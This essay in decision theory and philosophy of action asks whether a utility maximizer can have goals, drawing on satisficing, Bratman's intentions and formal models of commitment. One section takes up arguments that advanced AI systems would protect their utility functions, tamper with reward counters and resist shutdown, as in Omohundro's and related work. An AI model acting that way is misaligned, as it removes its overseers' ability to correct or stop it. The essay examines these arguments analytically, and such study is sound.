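# Whether an agent that always seeks something better can have a goal

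## The puzzle and the terms it uses

Decision theory is the formal study of how an agent should choose among options. In its standard model, a rational agent is a maximizer (many writers say "optimizer"), which means it takes the best available option by its own ranking. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something for a purpose, more often describe agents as having goals. A goal is an outcome that an agent has adopted as something to bring about and that guides its conduct over time. The two descriptions do not fit together easily, because people tend to keep a goal even when something slightly better turns up, which a maximizer would not do.

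The philosopher Patricia Greenspan illustrates the difficulty with a traveler who can spend a week in Rome or on the Riviera, but not both. Either would be excellent. If she is still planning at home and judges Rome the better of the two, she has every reason to book Rome. In a second version, she is already happily settled on the Riviera when someone offers her a move to Rome, and she agrees that going would make her holiday better. Greenspan thinks she could decline without being irrational, since what she has is good enough.

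Suppose each day on the Riviera is worth 10 to her, each day in Rome is worth 11, and moving takes no money, effort or time. With five days left, staying is worth 50 and moving is worth 55, so a maximizer moves. If someone in Rome then offers her a third town at 12 a day, she moves again, and she keeps moving as long as the offers improve. With one such offer every morning after the first, she would collect 10 on the first day, 11 on the second and so on up to 16 on the seventh. Her total for the week would be 91, compared with 70 if she had stayed on the Riviera. She has done very well by her own ranking, but it is hard to say where she was trying to spend her holiday.

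### Maximizers and satisficers

The 10 and the 11 are utilities, numbers that represent how highly an agent ranks an outcome. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the philosopher Michael Byron treats utility as a numerical index of preference. When outcomes are uncertain, a maximizer multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Philosophers disagree over whether utility also measures something that the agent pursues, as a miser pursues money. If it is only an index, we can tell from "11 against 10" that the traveler ranks Rome higher, but not what, if anything, she is pursuing.

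The usual alternative to the maximizer is the satisficer, an agent that stops searching once it finds an option that is good enough. The lowest value that counts as good enough is the agent's aspiration level. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out the computations that maximizing requires. He proposed a simpler scheme, in which every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory and the agent takes the first satisfactory option it comes to. One of his examples is a man selling a house who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse the $16,000 before he knows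 whether anyone will bid more, and that a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to a finer one. Neither reply applies to the traveler on the Riviera, because she has both options in front of her at once and knows the finer scale.

*On the meaning and measurement of maximization* quotes Simon's 1956 paper, where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". In his account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A satisficer who keeps meeting better options may therefore end up with standards close to a maximizer's.

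An agent with a threshold may still be a maximizer rather than a satisficer. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the acceptance price for a maximizing seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, this price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and continuing in the best way, and he can find it by working backward from the last day. Suppose the highest offer each day is equally likely to be any sum from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on day three. Day three is then worth $15,000 on average, so on day two he should accept anything higher. Half the time he will get such an offer, averaging $17,500, and half the time he will refuse and expect $15,000 from day three. The start of day two is therefore worth $16,250 to him, and that is his acceptance price on day one.

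The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, defines the two agents by their reasons for stopping. A satisficer stops because the option in hand is good enough, while a maximizer stops because it has run out of options or time, or because looking further is not worthwhile. In Schmidtz's formula, looking further is not worthwhile when P × U − C falls below zero, where P is the chance of finding something better, U is what finding it would be worth, and C is the cost of the search. For the traveler, P is 1 because Rome is on offer, U is 1 for each remaining day, and C is 0. The result stays above zero, so the maximizer has no reason to stop.

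The satisficer's stopping rule doesn't settle her next step either, because it governs when she stops looking, and she wasn't looking when the offer of Rome came. Henden (2006), in *Is Genuine Satisficing Rational?*, distinguishes two views of satisficing. On the common view, an agent may take an option she judges good enough without knowing whether it is the best. On a more radical view, she may take it even when she knows a better one is available. A traveler who stays on the Riviera needs the radical view, and *We Are Optimizers*, a critique of satisficing, places Greenspan among those who defend it even when the best option is as easy to take as to leave. Her motive matters too. *How to think about satisficing* does not count someone as satisficing if she aims at the best but stays because of a competing consideration, such as a promise to a friend. A satisficer stays because the good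 enough option gets her what she really wants.

Byron explains why staying looks odd to a maximizer. Someone with a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz prefers the Zinfandel. If her preference already reflects every reason she has, the fact that the Shiraz is satisfactory seems to give her no further reason to choose it. Likewise, the 11 for Rome already accounts for the traveler's fondness for where she is. This argument is about whether a traveler who declines Rome is rational, while the puzzle about goals comes from the traveler who accepts.

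### The argument and the ways out of it

Suppose she had made a week on the Riviera her goal. A goal usually comes with an intention, which is a commitment to a course of action that shapes later planning. Because she intends to stay until Sunday, she hires a boat for Thursday and asks a friend to join her on Friday. Goals and intentions have inertia, which means that once adopted, they tend to stay in place unless something prompts the agent to reconsider them. Reconsidering a goal means reopening the question of whether to keep it. Revising means replacing a goal, or changing a plan, after reconsidering it. If the offer of Rome makes her think again about staying, she has reconsidered her goal, but she revises it only if she goes. Settling on something means adopting it and resolving to stick with it, which is more than just ending the search.

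The puzzle is then a short argument:

1. Having a goal includes some resistance to dropping it.
2. A maximizer drops any aim once something better is available.
3. So a maximizer has no goals.

"Aim" here means whatever the agent is currently working toward, whether or not that counts as a goal, so premise (2) does not assume an answer to the puzzle.

Ordinary usage supports the claim that a goal is something an agent does not readily drop. A student who says that her goal is to become a doctor, but who would switch to law on hearing that law is slightly better, seems to have reported a current favorite rather than a goal. Michael Bratman's planning theory (1987) includes a related claim about intentions. According to a review of his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, his view is that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

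The claim about maximizers is nearly true by definition. Let U(g) be the utility of the current aim and U(a) that of an alternative. An agent resists dropping g if there is some margin m, greater than zero, such that it keeps g whenever U(a) − U(g) is smaller than m. A maximizer has no such margin, because it switches whenever the difference is positive. An agent might also resist by never comparing the two, but a maximizer that ignores a better option that is visible and freely available is failing to maximize.

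Someone may reply that goals need no inertia, so even something held for a single morning can be a goal. On this view, the traveler's goal was the Riviera until the offer came and Rome afterwards. But "goal" then means little more than "top of the current ranking", and the idea that a goal guides conduct over time is mostly lost.

Another possible reply is that goals do resist being dropped, but the maximizer has one that it never drops, which is to get the best overall. On this view, that is its final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, and the Riviera and Rome were only means to it. Dropping a means doesn't abandon the final goal, just as a passenger who changes trains doesn't give up her destination. Schmidtz describes a person whose many goals all fall under the goal of making life as a whole go well, though he doubts that happiness can be a concrete goal like finding a house.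 The reply depends on whether "the best, whatever it turns out to be" is an outcome that anyone can adopt as a goal and work toward.

One can also object that a maximizer doesn't drop its aims so easily. It may do best by staying put, most obviously when moving has drawbacks, and if it weighs those drawbacks correctly, it may behave much as a committed person does. The easiest version of this reply fails in the Riviera case, where moving has no drawbacks, so its defenders must find some other benefit of staying or argue that such cases are too rare to matter.

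The remaining option is to accept that a maximizer has a ranking but no goals, and that its utilities are an index of what it would choose. Its conduct may still be orderly and successful by its own measure, as the week worth 91 was. But people plainly have goals, so anyone who accepts this conclusion must also hold either that people are not maximizers or that decision theory models their choices but not their goals.

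### Abandoning an aim and standing ready to abandon it

A maximizer may keep one aim for life if nothing better ever appears, so premise (2) does not imply that maximizers are fickle. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that something better than a maximizer's current aim becomes available. The chance that it still has the same aim after forty years is 0.99 to the fortieth power, or about 67 percent. About two thirds of such maximizers would therefore keep the same aim for all forty years, and they would differ from the rest only by luck, since all were equally ready to switch.

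The puzzle concerns that readiness, which is a disposition. An agent can have it for a lifetime without acting on it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. An agent with a firm goal may also abandon it. If a wildfire closes the hotel and the traveler goes to Rome, her departure is no evidence that the Riviera was never her goal, because an agent can resist dropping a goal and still drop it for a strong enough reason. We therefore learn little from a long record of staying or leaving unless we also know which options were offered and how the agent ranked them. The better test is what the agent would do if a slightly better option appeared.

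This raises a second difficulty, which is how much readiness to reconsider is compatible with having a goal. Nobody supposes that an agent must keep a goal whatever happens, and a traveler who would stay in the path of the fire has something closer to a fixation. The override threshold is how much better an alternative must look before an agent reopens a settled choice. With a threshold of zero, the traveler reopens the question for Rome at 11 a day. With a threshold of 3, she passes up Rome and reconsiders only for a town at 13 or more. With a threshold of 1,000, she will probably never reconsider. Ordinary commitment lies somewhere between these extremes, and the three-step argument does not determine where.

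The utilities alone cannot fix the threshold, because they have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying every number in the case by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 10. Adding 100 to every number instead changes Rome from 10 percent better than the Riviera to less than 1 percent better. The threshold has to be measured against something else, such as the cost of thinking again. Simon considered a measure of this kind in 1955. He wrote that if one could put pay-offs and the cost of discovering alternatives on a single scale, one could speak of an "optimal degree of persistence" and call one organism more rational than another for persisting more. By persistence he meant widening the search for a satisfactory option instead of lowering the aspiration level, not staying with a choice already made. He doubted that the measure would help the agent much, because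 agents generally do not know these costs.

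## How much persistence having a goal requires

The argument that maximizers have no goals starts from the premise that having a goal includes some resistance to dropping it. The premise doesn't specify how much resistance is needed, or which reasons for dropping the goal the agent must resist. If an agent must keep a goal until it is achieved or becomes impossible, maximizers have no goals, but neither do most people. If an agent only has to keep a goal until it prefers something else, maximizers have as many goals as anyone.

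### What intentions do

The best-known case for persistence is in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), although his subject is intentions rather than goals. Bratman argues that an intention is a different kind of state from a desire. A traveler may want to spend a week on the Riviera and also want to spend that week in Rome, in which case she still has to weigh one desire against the other. Once she intends to go to the Riviera, she has decided, and when the day comes she will normally leave for the station without weighing the options again. In Bratman's terms, her intention controls her conduct, while a desire only influences it. Her intention also has inertia, meaning that she will tend to keep it rather than reconsider.

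In the meantime, her intention affects what she thinks about. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who built logical models of Bratman's theory, describe two roles that intentions play in deliberation in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. An intention poses problems, such as how to reach the Riviera and where to stay. It also rules out conflicting options, so the traveler need not evaluate a cheap flight to Oslo for the same week.

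Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack later built this screening into a design for an artificial planning agent. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the agent by default ignores options that conflict with its plans, but a separate mechanism can override this and put an option back under consideration. In his example, someone has train tickets and a hotel for a Broadway musical when one of her favorite artists announces a concert in Washington for the same time. She may reconsider her plan and still go to New York.

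Bratman thinks people need such states because they have limited time and knowledge. An agent that compared all its options at every moment would never get anything done, and it would often compare them badly. Such states save effort only if the override mechanism takes less effort than deliberation. Otherwise, as Cariani points out, the agent could deliberate from scratch all the time. He cites Pollack and Marc Ringuette's remark that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple.

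Choosing between the Riviera at 10 a day and Rome at 11 takes only very simple deliberation. Bratman's argument therefore explains why busy people need states that resist reconsideration, but it gives no reason for an agent with unlimited ability to calculate to have them. It does not show that resisting reconsideration is part of what a goal is.

### Goals without plans

It is also unclear whether an account of intentions carries over to goals. Someone can have a goal for years, such as learning Italian, without any plan for achieving it. Bratman describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both gives him a better chance of hitting one. Bratman holds that a rational agent does not intend things it believes it cannot achieve together, so the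 player cannot rationally intend to hit both targets, and it would be arbitrary to say that he intends to hit only the left one. Yet he is aiming at each. If these two aims are goals, then goals lack this feature of intentions, and they might lack inertia too.

The logical models exclude such cases by definition. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) count an agent's desires as goals only if they are consistent with one another and the agent has chosen them and believes it can achieve them. The player does not have both goals under this definition.

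Psychologists also tend to treat goals as close to intentions. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behavior. They distinguish a goal from its utility and from the actions that lead to it. They report that people resist dropping goals, based on experiments that compare choices between the same options before and after someone has selected a goal, but they do not include this resistance in their definition. They do include it in their account of intentions, where stability means that reopening an intention takes more contrary evidence than forming it took.

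The traveler shows this asymmetry if an advantage of 1 a day is enough for her to choose Rome while she is still at home, but not once she has settled on the Riviera. A maximizer would choose Rome for that advantage both times.

Holton and colleagues also note that people can be rigid about a goal and flexible about how to reach it. When the usual shop is out of lasagne sheets, a cook may drive all the way to another shop instead of making something else. She changes her plan when she sees the empty shelf but keeps her goal. Someone who keeps changing plans may therefore be very persistent, and someone with no plan can still be unwilling to drop a goal. The person who wants to learn Italian shows this if she turns down a free Spanish course that she thinks would be slightly more useful.

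### Formal definitions of persistence

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to specify exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their definition. An agent has a persistent goal p when three conditions hold:

- It believes that p is not yet true.
- It has chosen that p be true later.
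- Before it gives up that choice, it will come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

A second version adds another condition for dropping the goal. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) use a form in which the agent has a reason q for keeping its goal p. The agent keeps p until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. They call the version without q "fanatical". Suppose the traveler chose the Riviera to rest after a hard winter. In the fanatical version she keeps her goal until she has spent the week there or believes she cannot. In the second version she may also drop it if she no longer wants to rest.

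Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment to an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as the intended outcome is still one of its goals. The table shows what each definition implies if a wildfire makes the week on the Riviera impossible, and if Rome becomes available at 11 a day.

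| Commitment to the Riviera | Wildfire | Offer of Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded, or fanatical | May drop it | Keeps it |
| Persistent for the sake of rest | May drop it | Keeps it while she still wants to rest |
| Open-minded | May drop it | Depends on whether the Riviera is still her goal |

A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever, so a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, whether or not it has. If the traveler were blindly committed, she could stop intending to spend the week on the Riviera after the fire only by persuading herself that she had already spent it there. Having a goal doesn't require that much persistence.

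A maximizer cannot be single-minded about the Riviera if a better option such as Rome might come up, but it can easily be open-minded, because its goals can change whenever its ranking does. Open-minded commitment does not help us with the first premise, though, because it makes intentions last as long as goals do, and we are still asking how long goals must last.

The definitions also differ in whether an agent can meet them by luck. Cohen and Levesque's theory evaluates a persistent goal along a single course of events. If no better offer happens to arrive before Sunday, a maximizer on the Riviera meets even the fanatical definition, although it would have left for Rome at once if offered the chance. Rao and Georgeff use a tree of possible futures. Their agent must keep its intention along every branch until one of the permitted conditions holds, so the lucky maximizer fails if the offer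 of Rome arrives on any branch. Since the puzzle is about how ready an agent is to switch, the test that covers every branch is better.

### "Nothing better is available" as a reason

The version of the definition with a reason q seems to let the maximizer have goals. Levesque and colleagues put very little restriction on q. They suggest, for example, that it could lapse on an expiry date. So let p be "I spend the week on the Riviera" and let q be "nothing better is available". The agent now keeps p until it believes that it has spent the week there, that it cannot, or that something better has come up. A maximizer does this, since it turns down worse towns, does not leave without a reason, and leaves when it hears that Rome is better. By this definition every maximizer has persistent goals, so the argument fails if its first premise requires no more than this.

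An agent can have this kind of persistence and hardly be committed at all. If a friend says he will come to dinner unless something better turns up, the host learns that dinner is currently his first choice, but she would be unwise to count on him. He has implied that he won't stay home on a whim, but not that he would resist a better invitation, which is the kind of resistance at issue.

By contrast, Levesque and colleagues mostly use q for cases like the traveler's wish to rest, where one goal serves another. She loses her reason for being on the Riviera if she stops wanting to rest. She keeps it if Rome becomes available, even if Rome would be a better holiday, because she still wants to rest. "Nothing better is available" is a claim about all the other options, so any better option makes it false, even when nothing about the Riviera or her need for rest has changed.

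One could also put an override threshold into q, such as "nothing available is better by 3 a day or more". The definition can then describe any degree of persistence, but it doesn't specify the minimum that a goal requires. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest that a better theory would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority. That would still leave the minimum unspecified, because it depends on whether an advantage of 1 a day is enough to give Rome a higher priority.

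Singh (1991) raises a similar problem in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*. He imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars so that the history books will mention him, but then realizes that he does not want to suffer through the training. Joe has not succeeded, he has not learned that the trip is impossible, and he may still want to be in the history books, so under either version of Cohen and Levesque's definition he must keep his intention. That is plainly too strict, but the definition could be relaxed so that an agent keeps an intention only as long as doing so is useful. Singh objects that this is a tautology about rational agents, and that it makes intentions redundant, because an agent that works out what is best for it in each situation can act on the answer and gains nothing from also having an intention.

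He proposes to measure commitment by how much effort an agent will put in before it reconsiders. The agent sets this limit when it deliberates, ideally equal to the utility it expects from success. Someone committed to being at the airport by six who cannot find a taxi will walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a ride. If the traveler has five days left on the Riviera, each worth 10 to her, she would put up with about 50 worth of trouble before reconsidering.

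This is resistance to obstacles, and maximizers can have a lot of it. Suppose the traveler's only alternative is to go home, where the five days would be worth 20 to her. If she is a maximizer, she will accept up to 30 in trouble and expense to stay on the Riviera. An observer who watched her deal with a strike, a flooded room and a lost passport would probably say she had a goal, and he would be surprised to see her leave the next morning for a slightly better holiday. Maximizers would satisfy the first premise if it required only resistance to obstacles, so the argument works only if the premise requires resistance to better alternatives.

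### Whether a present preference is enough

Some writers don't require that kind of resistance. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, treat a goal as the most preferred of an agent's acceptable outcomes. In their example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a movie at home, so visiting John is her goal. If she learns that he is away, it remains her goal, but she now intends to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues set aside the conditions for dropping a goal, so in their model a maximizer has a goal whenever it has a favorite outcome. Even within Bratman's tradition, the agent in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* may reconsider its intentions simply because it prefers a different set.

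This model is a reasonable way to work out what Alice should do on Saturday, but it is worse at describing what she has been trying to do all year, because it does not distinguish an outcome that has just reached the top of her list from one she has pursued for months.

The philosophers J. David Velleman and Michael Ridge argue, against Bratman, that intentions consist of beliefs and desires. Their accounts do not show that a strong present preference that guides action is all a goal needs, because both include more than a preference. On Ridge's account, someone who intends to do a thing wants to do it more than anything she takes to be incompatible with it, and she also wants not to deliberate about it any further. The second desire gives her a motive not to reconsider, so Ridge's account keeps inertia and explains it. Velleman identifies an intention with an expectation that one will act,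 which helps to bring the action about. A traveler who expects to spend the week on the Riviera has that expectation in addition to her ranking. Freeing goals from persistence altogether would require a cruder reduction, on which intending something is just wanting it most.

The philosopher Richard Holton (not the Holton who wrote about stubborn goals) rejects the reduction because of what happens when people resist temptation. Suppose someone resolves in the evening to go running at six. When the alarm rings, she wants more than anything to stay in bed, but she gets up anyway. A defender of the reduction can say that she must also have had a stronger desire to keep her resolution. Holton replies that keeping a resolution takes effort and does not feel like letting the strongest desire win.

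His reply is persuasive against the crude reduction but less so against Ridge, who can say that a conflict between two strong desires is also tiring. The first premise does not depend on who is right. It concerns whether an agent with a goal has something besides its current ranking that keeps it on course, and desires could do that as well as a separate state could. Cariani makes a similar point about artificial agents, whose designers can give intentions a special role without deciding what intentions consist of.

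### How strong the premise can be

The fanatical standard is too strong. By that standard, Joe never had the goal of going to Mars, and the theatergoer did not have the goal of seeing a Broadway show if she was willing to give it up for her favorite artist. Yet both had plainly adopted an aim and begun to act on it. People also abandon careers and half-written novels because something much better comes along, and we do not usually conclude that they never had those goals.

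The premise that having a goal requires even modest persistence should cover only goals that guide conduct over time. Someone who lunges to catch a falling glass has a purpose, but it is over too quickly for persistence to matter. The premise also can't require people to resist switching from everything they happen to be pursuing. A woman on her way to see one film may gladly switch to a slightly better one on the next screen. We would normally say that her goal was to see a film, and that she had no particular attachment to the first one.

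A weaker claim remains, that adopting a goal must make some difference to what an agent does later. Imagine two travelers on the Riviera with the same ranking and beliefs. One chose the Riviera a month ago, and the other got off at the wrong station this morning. Both are now offered Rome. If they are maximizers, they both go, because their histories give them no reason to act differently. But if the first traveler has made the Riviera her goal, there should be at least some small advantage that would persuade the second to leave but not her. That advantage need not be as large as 1 a day.

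Ordinary flexible people meet this standard. They change course for a good enough reason, and they may reconsider often, but they do not treat every settled question as still open. Maximizers do not meet the standard, so the three-step argument still holds in this form.

Having a goal is best treated as a matter of degree. This answers the objection that the line is now too fine to matter, because a traveler who would ignore an advantage of 0.01 a day has a goal and a maximizer has none, yet in practice they would almost always do the same thing. The traveler has only a very weak goal of staying on the Riviera, which is how most people would describe her if they knew how little it would take to move her. A medical student who would leave for law only if it were far better has a much stronger goal.

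## Whether seeking the best is itself a goal

A defender of the traveler who leaves the Riviera for Rome can say that she changed only her means and kept her final goal of getting the best. Whether that is right depends on what an agent wants when it chooses the option with the highest utility.

### Points and rankings

Utility sometimes measures something the agent is trying to get. In Tileworld, a simulated world built by Pollack and Ringuette, an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 10 points when one worth 50 opens beside it, and it goes for that one instead. Its plan has changed, but it is clearly still trying to earn points.

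A Tileworld agent's goal may not be the highest score. Cariani imagines one that aims to reach a certain total as early as possible. If it is 10 points short, a nearby 10-point hole is worth more to it than a 50-point hole across the grid. We have to know the agent's goal before we can assign the right utilities to the holes.

The usual justifications of standard decision theory "start with an agent's preferences among acts" and work out from these what her probabilities and utilities must be. Naive applications of the theory instead take probabilities and utilities as given and calculate which act the agent should choose. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran draws this contrast in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), in a passage that Cariani quotes.

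The traveler's numbers could come from such a calculation. Suppose she ranks Rome first, the Riviera second and going home last, and we set a day in Rome at 11 and a day at home at 4. We offer her either a certain day on the Riviera or a gamble between Rome and home, and adjust the chance of Rome until she is indifferent. If that happens at 6 in 7, the Riviera must be worth 6/7 × 11 + 1/7 × 4, which is 10. The 10 describes which gambles she would take. She did not use it to decide, and it is not an amount of anything she would receive on the Riviera.

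A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences are orderly enough has utilities and probabilities of this kind. Easwaran points out that on the orthodox view, maximizing expected utility is then no longer an instruction for her to follow, because having these utilities just means having preferences that fit them. Any utilities and probabilities that don't fit her preferences are not hers.

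This is awkward for the traveler's defender, because a goal is something an agent can work toward and miss. The Tileworld agent can choose badly and finish with few points. The traveler's preferences can be too disorderly to yield any utilities, but if they are orderly, whatever she prefers counts as having the highest expected utility. The same is true of a monk, or someone who would refuse every offer to leave the Riviera. If "maximize utility" were a goal, all of them would share it, and we still wouldn't know what any of them was trying to do.

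Some philosophers think that utilities are more than constructions. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) reports that nearly all decision theorists are convinced that expected utility theory refines everyday explanations in terms of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can neither explain what utilities are nor justify maximizing them. Easwaran would rather start from utilities and derive from them what an agent ought to prefer, though he does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

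Suppose, then, that the 10 and the 11 measure how strongly the traveler desires the Riviera and Rome. The strength of her desire for Rome is a fact about how she feels about Rome. Her defender still has to show that she also desires some further thing, of which Rome would supply 11 units and the Riviera 10.

The defender can more plausibly make the more modest claim that goals can be vague. The traveler may have the goal of a good holiday, just as the woman who switched screens had the goal of seeing a film. But a consistent maximizer would also give up the holiday for a better use of the week, and its plans for the week for a better use of the year. Each time, the defender has to describe the lasting goal more broadly, until it is only "whatever ranks highest".

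### Why a maximizer might never change its final goal

When utility measures something the agent pursues, a maximizer arguably holds its final goal more firmly than any person does. Suppose an agent values only stamps, and someone offers to alter it so that it values only coins. It expects to collect 100 stamps if it refuses, or 500 coins and 5 accidental stamps if it accepts. It decides while it still values stamps, so it compares 100 stamps with 5 and refuses, however many coins it is promised.

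In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that for reasons like this, almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules they use to assign utilities to outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in 2012. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates it with a machine that values only paperclips and has begun to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine would decide by working out which goal would lead to more paperclips.

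The stamp collector cannot come across a better final goal the way the traveler may always hear of a better town, because for the stamp collector "better" means "more stamps". So even if a maximizer drops any aim once something better is available, it is unlikely to drop its final goal.

The agent can still have reason to change its goal. Suppose a dealer offers it 96 stamps if it then becomes a coin collector. With the 5 it would pick up later, it would have 101 stamps instead of 100, so it accepts. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes similar bargains. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) mentions an agent that gives itself a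 desire for costly revenge and reveals this desire to its enemies so that they leave it alone.

In these bargains, the agent changes its goal for the sake of what it valued before the change. A father might agree to stop loving his children if that were the only way to save their lives, and we wouldn't conclude that he had never been committed to them. The stamp collector is committed to having more stamps in its collection, and it cares about its love of stamps only because that love usually helps the collection grow.

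The argument also depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act to gain reward. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. A stamp collector that didn't anticipate the consequences might take a pill for a headache without foreseeing that the pill would make it value coins instead. A stamp collector that judged each future by the goal it would have then would choose to become a coin collector if that meant having 500 coins rather than 100 stamps.

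An agent of that last kind does have a final goal, which is to score highly by whatever standard it has. Omohundro gives a related example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function rewards a larger count, the robot can stop playing chess and raise the number directly. Doing so achieves nothing if the function instead rewards winning games in the world. A maximizer therefore keeps a goal such as winning at chess only if its utilities depend on chess itself.

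*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to a related argument, that agents will resist being switched off because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Even if staying in operation helps with one goal, it may not help with an agent's final goals taken together. Similarly, preserving a goal may help with one final goal but not with all of them together. An agent that values both stamps and quiet might do better overall if it lost its interest in noisy auctions, even though it would then own fewer stamps.

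A more serious limitation for the traveler's defender is that the argument starts from an agent that already has a goal. Omohundro begins his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to achieve some goal. Later he appeals to a theorem that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. For instance, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and waste its resources. But avoiding such circles only gives an agent a consistent ranking, which need not be directed at anything in particular.

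The traveler, for example, would refuse a drug that would make her prefer staying at home, because by her present ranking it would leave her 6 a day worse off than the Riviera would. She would protect her ranking just as the stamp collector does, while still moving from town to town as the offers improved.

### Adopting a final goal for a reason

People seldom start out with one fixed final goal; they acquire goals as they go, often for reasons. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, a revision of a 1994 article, argues that people can choose a goal for one reason and pursue it for another. Suppose someone takes up medicine because her life will go better with a career than without one. This seems to help the defender, since medicine then looks like a means to a good life, which she should drop when law would serve her better. On Schmidtz's view, that conclusion does not follow, because her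 reason for choosing medicine need not be her reason for pursuing it.

His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. He calls her aim of settling on one a "maieutic end", after the Socratic method of midwifery. A maieutic end is one that someone achieves by coming to have other ends. Kate chooses surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. If she had chosen it only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. Her aim of settling on a career is different, because she achieves it by settling on surgery and still has a reason to pursue surgery after that aim lapses.

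Kate may still value having a career, but Schmidtz distinguishes valuing something from pursuing it. He always values his car, but he has to pursue it only if the parking brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

Schmidtz also considers the harder objection that Kate's career and marriage could both still be means to a broader aim. She wants a career because she wants to find things to live for, and she may never finish with that aim. He answers by imagining that her husband dies. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, her devotion should end when it stops serving that purpose, and she should start afresh in looking for someone else, but she can't. He adds that she had good reason to let herself become so attached, since a devotion that no longer depends on what she gets out of it gives her more to live for.

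This convincingly explains how people come to care about things. But the husband's death is a less direct test than a rival would be, because an attachment could outlast its usefulness out of habit. If Kate would have left him for someone who gave her slightly more to live for, she was not devoted to him for his own sake. Most devoted people would not leave, and many surgeons would not give up surgery for a similarly small gain.

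To acquire a final goal in Kate's way, a maximizer would have to judge the change by its present ranking, as the stamp collector judges the dealer's offer. Suppose Kate expects life as a devoted surgeon to be worth 90 to her, and life as a surgeon who is always ready to leave to be worth 60. Being ready to leave gives her a 1 in 10 chance of moving to something worth 95, so staying ready is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95, or 63.5. By her present ranking, she does better to become devoted, if she can.

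Now suppose she becomes devoted, the other career becomes available, and she declines it. Her devotion may have changed her ranking so that surgery now comes first, in which case she is still a maximizer but has a new final goal. Or she may still rank the other career higher, in which case she has stopped maximizing. Either way, she no longer treats surgery as a means to the best life by her old standard. If she accepts the other career instead, she was never devoted in the sense that made the life worth 90.

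The defender also assumes that every chain of reasons ends in one goal at the top. Schmidtz describes a chain that has no top. The wish to survive gives a person reason to find things to live for, and having them strengthens her will to survive. Survival then becomes a means of pursuing those things. He claims only that goals could develop this way, not that everyone's do.

Schmidtz also doubts that happiness could easily serve as the goal at the top. A student who says she wants to be a professional philosopher seems to have something to live for, but one who says all she wants is to be happy seems to still need something to live for. Similarly, he says that Kate's need for things to live for pushes her to choose but does not guide her choices as her decision to become a surgeon does. The goal of having "the best life overall" also gives Kate no help in deciding whether to apply to medical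 school until she has some other basis for judging lives.

### Agents with many values

The puzzle does not arise for a maximizer that pursues a single thing, such as stamps. Even if it switches auctions ten times a day, we can still say what it is trying to do. The puzzle also does not arise for a maximizer that values one particular person or project far more than any available alternative.

It does affect a maximizer with many values, none of which dominates. Suppose a woman values health, friendship, music and interesting work, and ranks possible lives by how much of each they contain. She would leave medicine for law, or the cello for a choir, if the mixture came out slightly better. Schmidtz argues that seeking the best in each part of a life can make the whole life worse, so she may have good reasons not to do it, and sometimes none of her options will be best. Apart from these cases,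 she would give up anything she is working on for something better.

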